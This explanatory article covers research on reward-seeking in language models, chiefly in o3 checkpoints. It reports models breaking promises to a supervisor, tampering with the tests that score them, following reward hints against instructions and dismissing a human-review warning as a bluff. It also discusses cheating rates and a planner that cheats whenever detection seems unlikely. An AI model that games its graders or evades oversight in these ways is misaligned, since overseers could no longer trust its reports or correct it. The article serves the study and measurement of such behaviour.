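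Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool in a coding task that required the tool. The figures show how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This resembles outcome devaluation, because the researchers changed what the model expected to earn reward without rewarding or punishing the behaviour. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would have produced similar figures in both columns. The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it read anything, so most of the gap comes from copies that became honest when they believed honesty was rewarded. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

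The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late checkpoint favored the grader's preference more strongly than the early one did. The checkpoints differed little on conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the late one had simply become better at learning from documents. The trend was strong on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

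To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run, before safety training, and mostly from short tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, points out that the experiments measure behaviour and don't locate a representation of the grader inside the model. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that reward training can make a language model choose actions by what it expects a grader to reward.

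### Whether learned hacking carries over

A model that has learned to exploit faulty tests might have learned tricks that work only on those tests, or a general tendency to give graders what they want. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to interfere with the tests that scored them. The invented documents mentioned only coding style, which is unrelated to those exploits.

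When choosing a style of quotation marks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the version trained to hack shifted by 86. The shift in the other model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently reported that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster. Learning a narrow trick would not make a model follow a grader's preference about quotation marks more closely, so something more general had changed, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

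Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on very different prompts. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on the o3 checkpoints and found no such behaviour. Successful hacking had been rare in that stretch of o3's training, so the two findings are compatible. They suggest that a model can become preoccupied with its grader without first learning to hack on a large scale.

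### Reward as an end or as a means

A model might try to get high grades because it values them, or because they protect something else it values, for instance by making developers less likely to retrain it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their experiment can't distinguish between them.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler conflict. The prompt given to o3 contained an instruction to give one kind of number and a hint that the opposite kind would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included a warning that humans would review its reasoning if it did, and in some cases it decided the warning was a bluff.

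This comes close to what Turner called a reward optimizer, an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. But the behavior was not clearly reliable, because how often it appeared depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the instructions.

One participant argued that only a model that cares about reward in the present episode would misbehave so openly, since a model with longer plans would hide its intentions. The counterargument was that nothing in training so far had made openness a disadvantage. Misbehaviour on this scale doesn't stop companies from releasing a model, so even a model with longer plans had little to lose by misbehaving openly. One researcher who had studied the late checkpoint thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is".

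### What a cheating rate measures

In June 2026, according to Højmark and colleagues, the non-profit evaluator METR reported a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. This result matters to anyone choosing an agent for similar work, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol wants reward more than the other models do.

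Suppose a planner cares only about its grade. A pass earns 1 point, getting caught cheating loses 10 points, and honest work passes half the time. If $c$ is the chance of getting caught, cheating earns $1-11c$ points on average and honest work earns 0.5. The planner will therefore cheat every time if it thinks $c$ is 4 per cent and never if it thinks $c$ is 5 per cent, even though its aim is the same in both cases.

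A high rate can also come from a system that never thinks about grades. Training may have given it a habit of taking shortcuts, or it may misjudge which methods the rules allow while trying to help the user.

Evaluators count cheating by what a model did, without having to establish why. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses an automated monitor to look for such actions, which may miss some. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise presents its figures as what its review tool detected, rather than as an absolute claim about any model.

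### An experiment to separate planners from habits

Suppose a model has learned from reward to write short summaries, which both its users and its grader have always preferred. Researchers make three copies and give each a different set of invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. They then freeze the parameters and ask for summaries without giving rewards or feedback. Four kinds of model would respond differently.

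| What the documents report | Fixed habit | Plans for what users want | Plans for grades as an end | Plans for grades as a means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now prefers long summaries; users still prefer short ones | Short | Short | Long | Long |
| Users now prefer long summaries; the grader still prefers short ones | Short | Long | Short | Short |
| The grader now prefers long summaries, but grades no longer affect the model; users still prefer short ones | Short | Short | Long | Short |

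The late o3 checkpoint behaved like the two kinds of grade-seeker in the first row. However, a model could pass this part of the test by following a simple learned rule, "do whatever you have read the grader likes", without predicting any consequences.

To rule that out, the researchers could split the information between two sets of documents. One set would report that the grader favours reports in blue folders, and the other that the office's second printer puts reports in blue folders. A model that plans for its grade should choose the second printer, even though no document connects the printer with the grader and nobody has rewarded that choice. The rats in the devaluation experiments had to combine two facts in the same way. If a probe could find the grade the model expects from each printer, the researchers could alter that expectation and see whether its choice changed too, as Bush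 and colleagues did with routes.

They would also need a comparison model to show that rewarded hacking, and not just more practice, had made the difference. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a suitable control, 50 steps of training on bug-fixing tasks. The researchers restored the tests before grading, so altering them could not bring reward.

The third row of the table would be the hardest to test. A model that pursues grades only as a means to another goal might still give some probability to their counting. Even 1 per cent would be reason enough to write a long summary if doing so didn't interfere with its other goals, and the model would then look exactly like one that pursues grades for their own sake. The researchers would have to make writing long summaries conflict with the model's other goals, and they may not know what those are.
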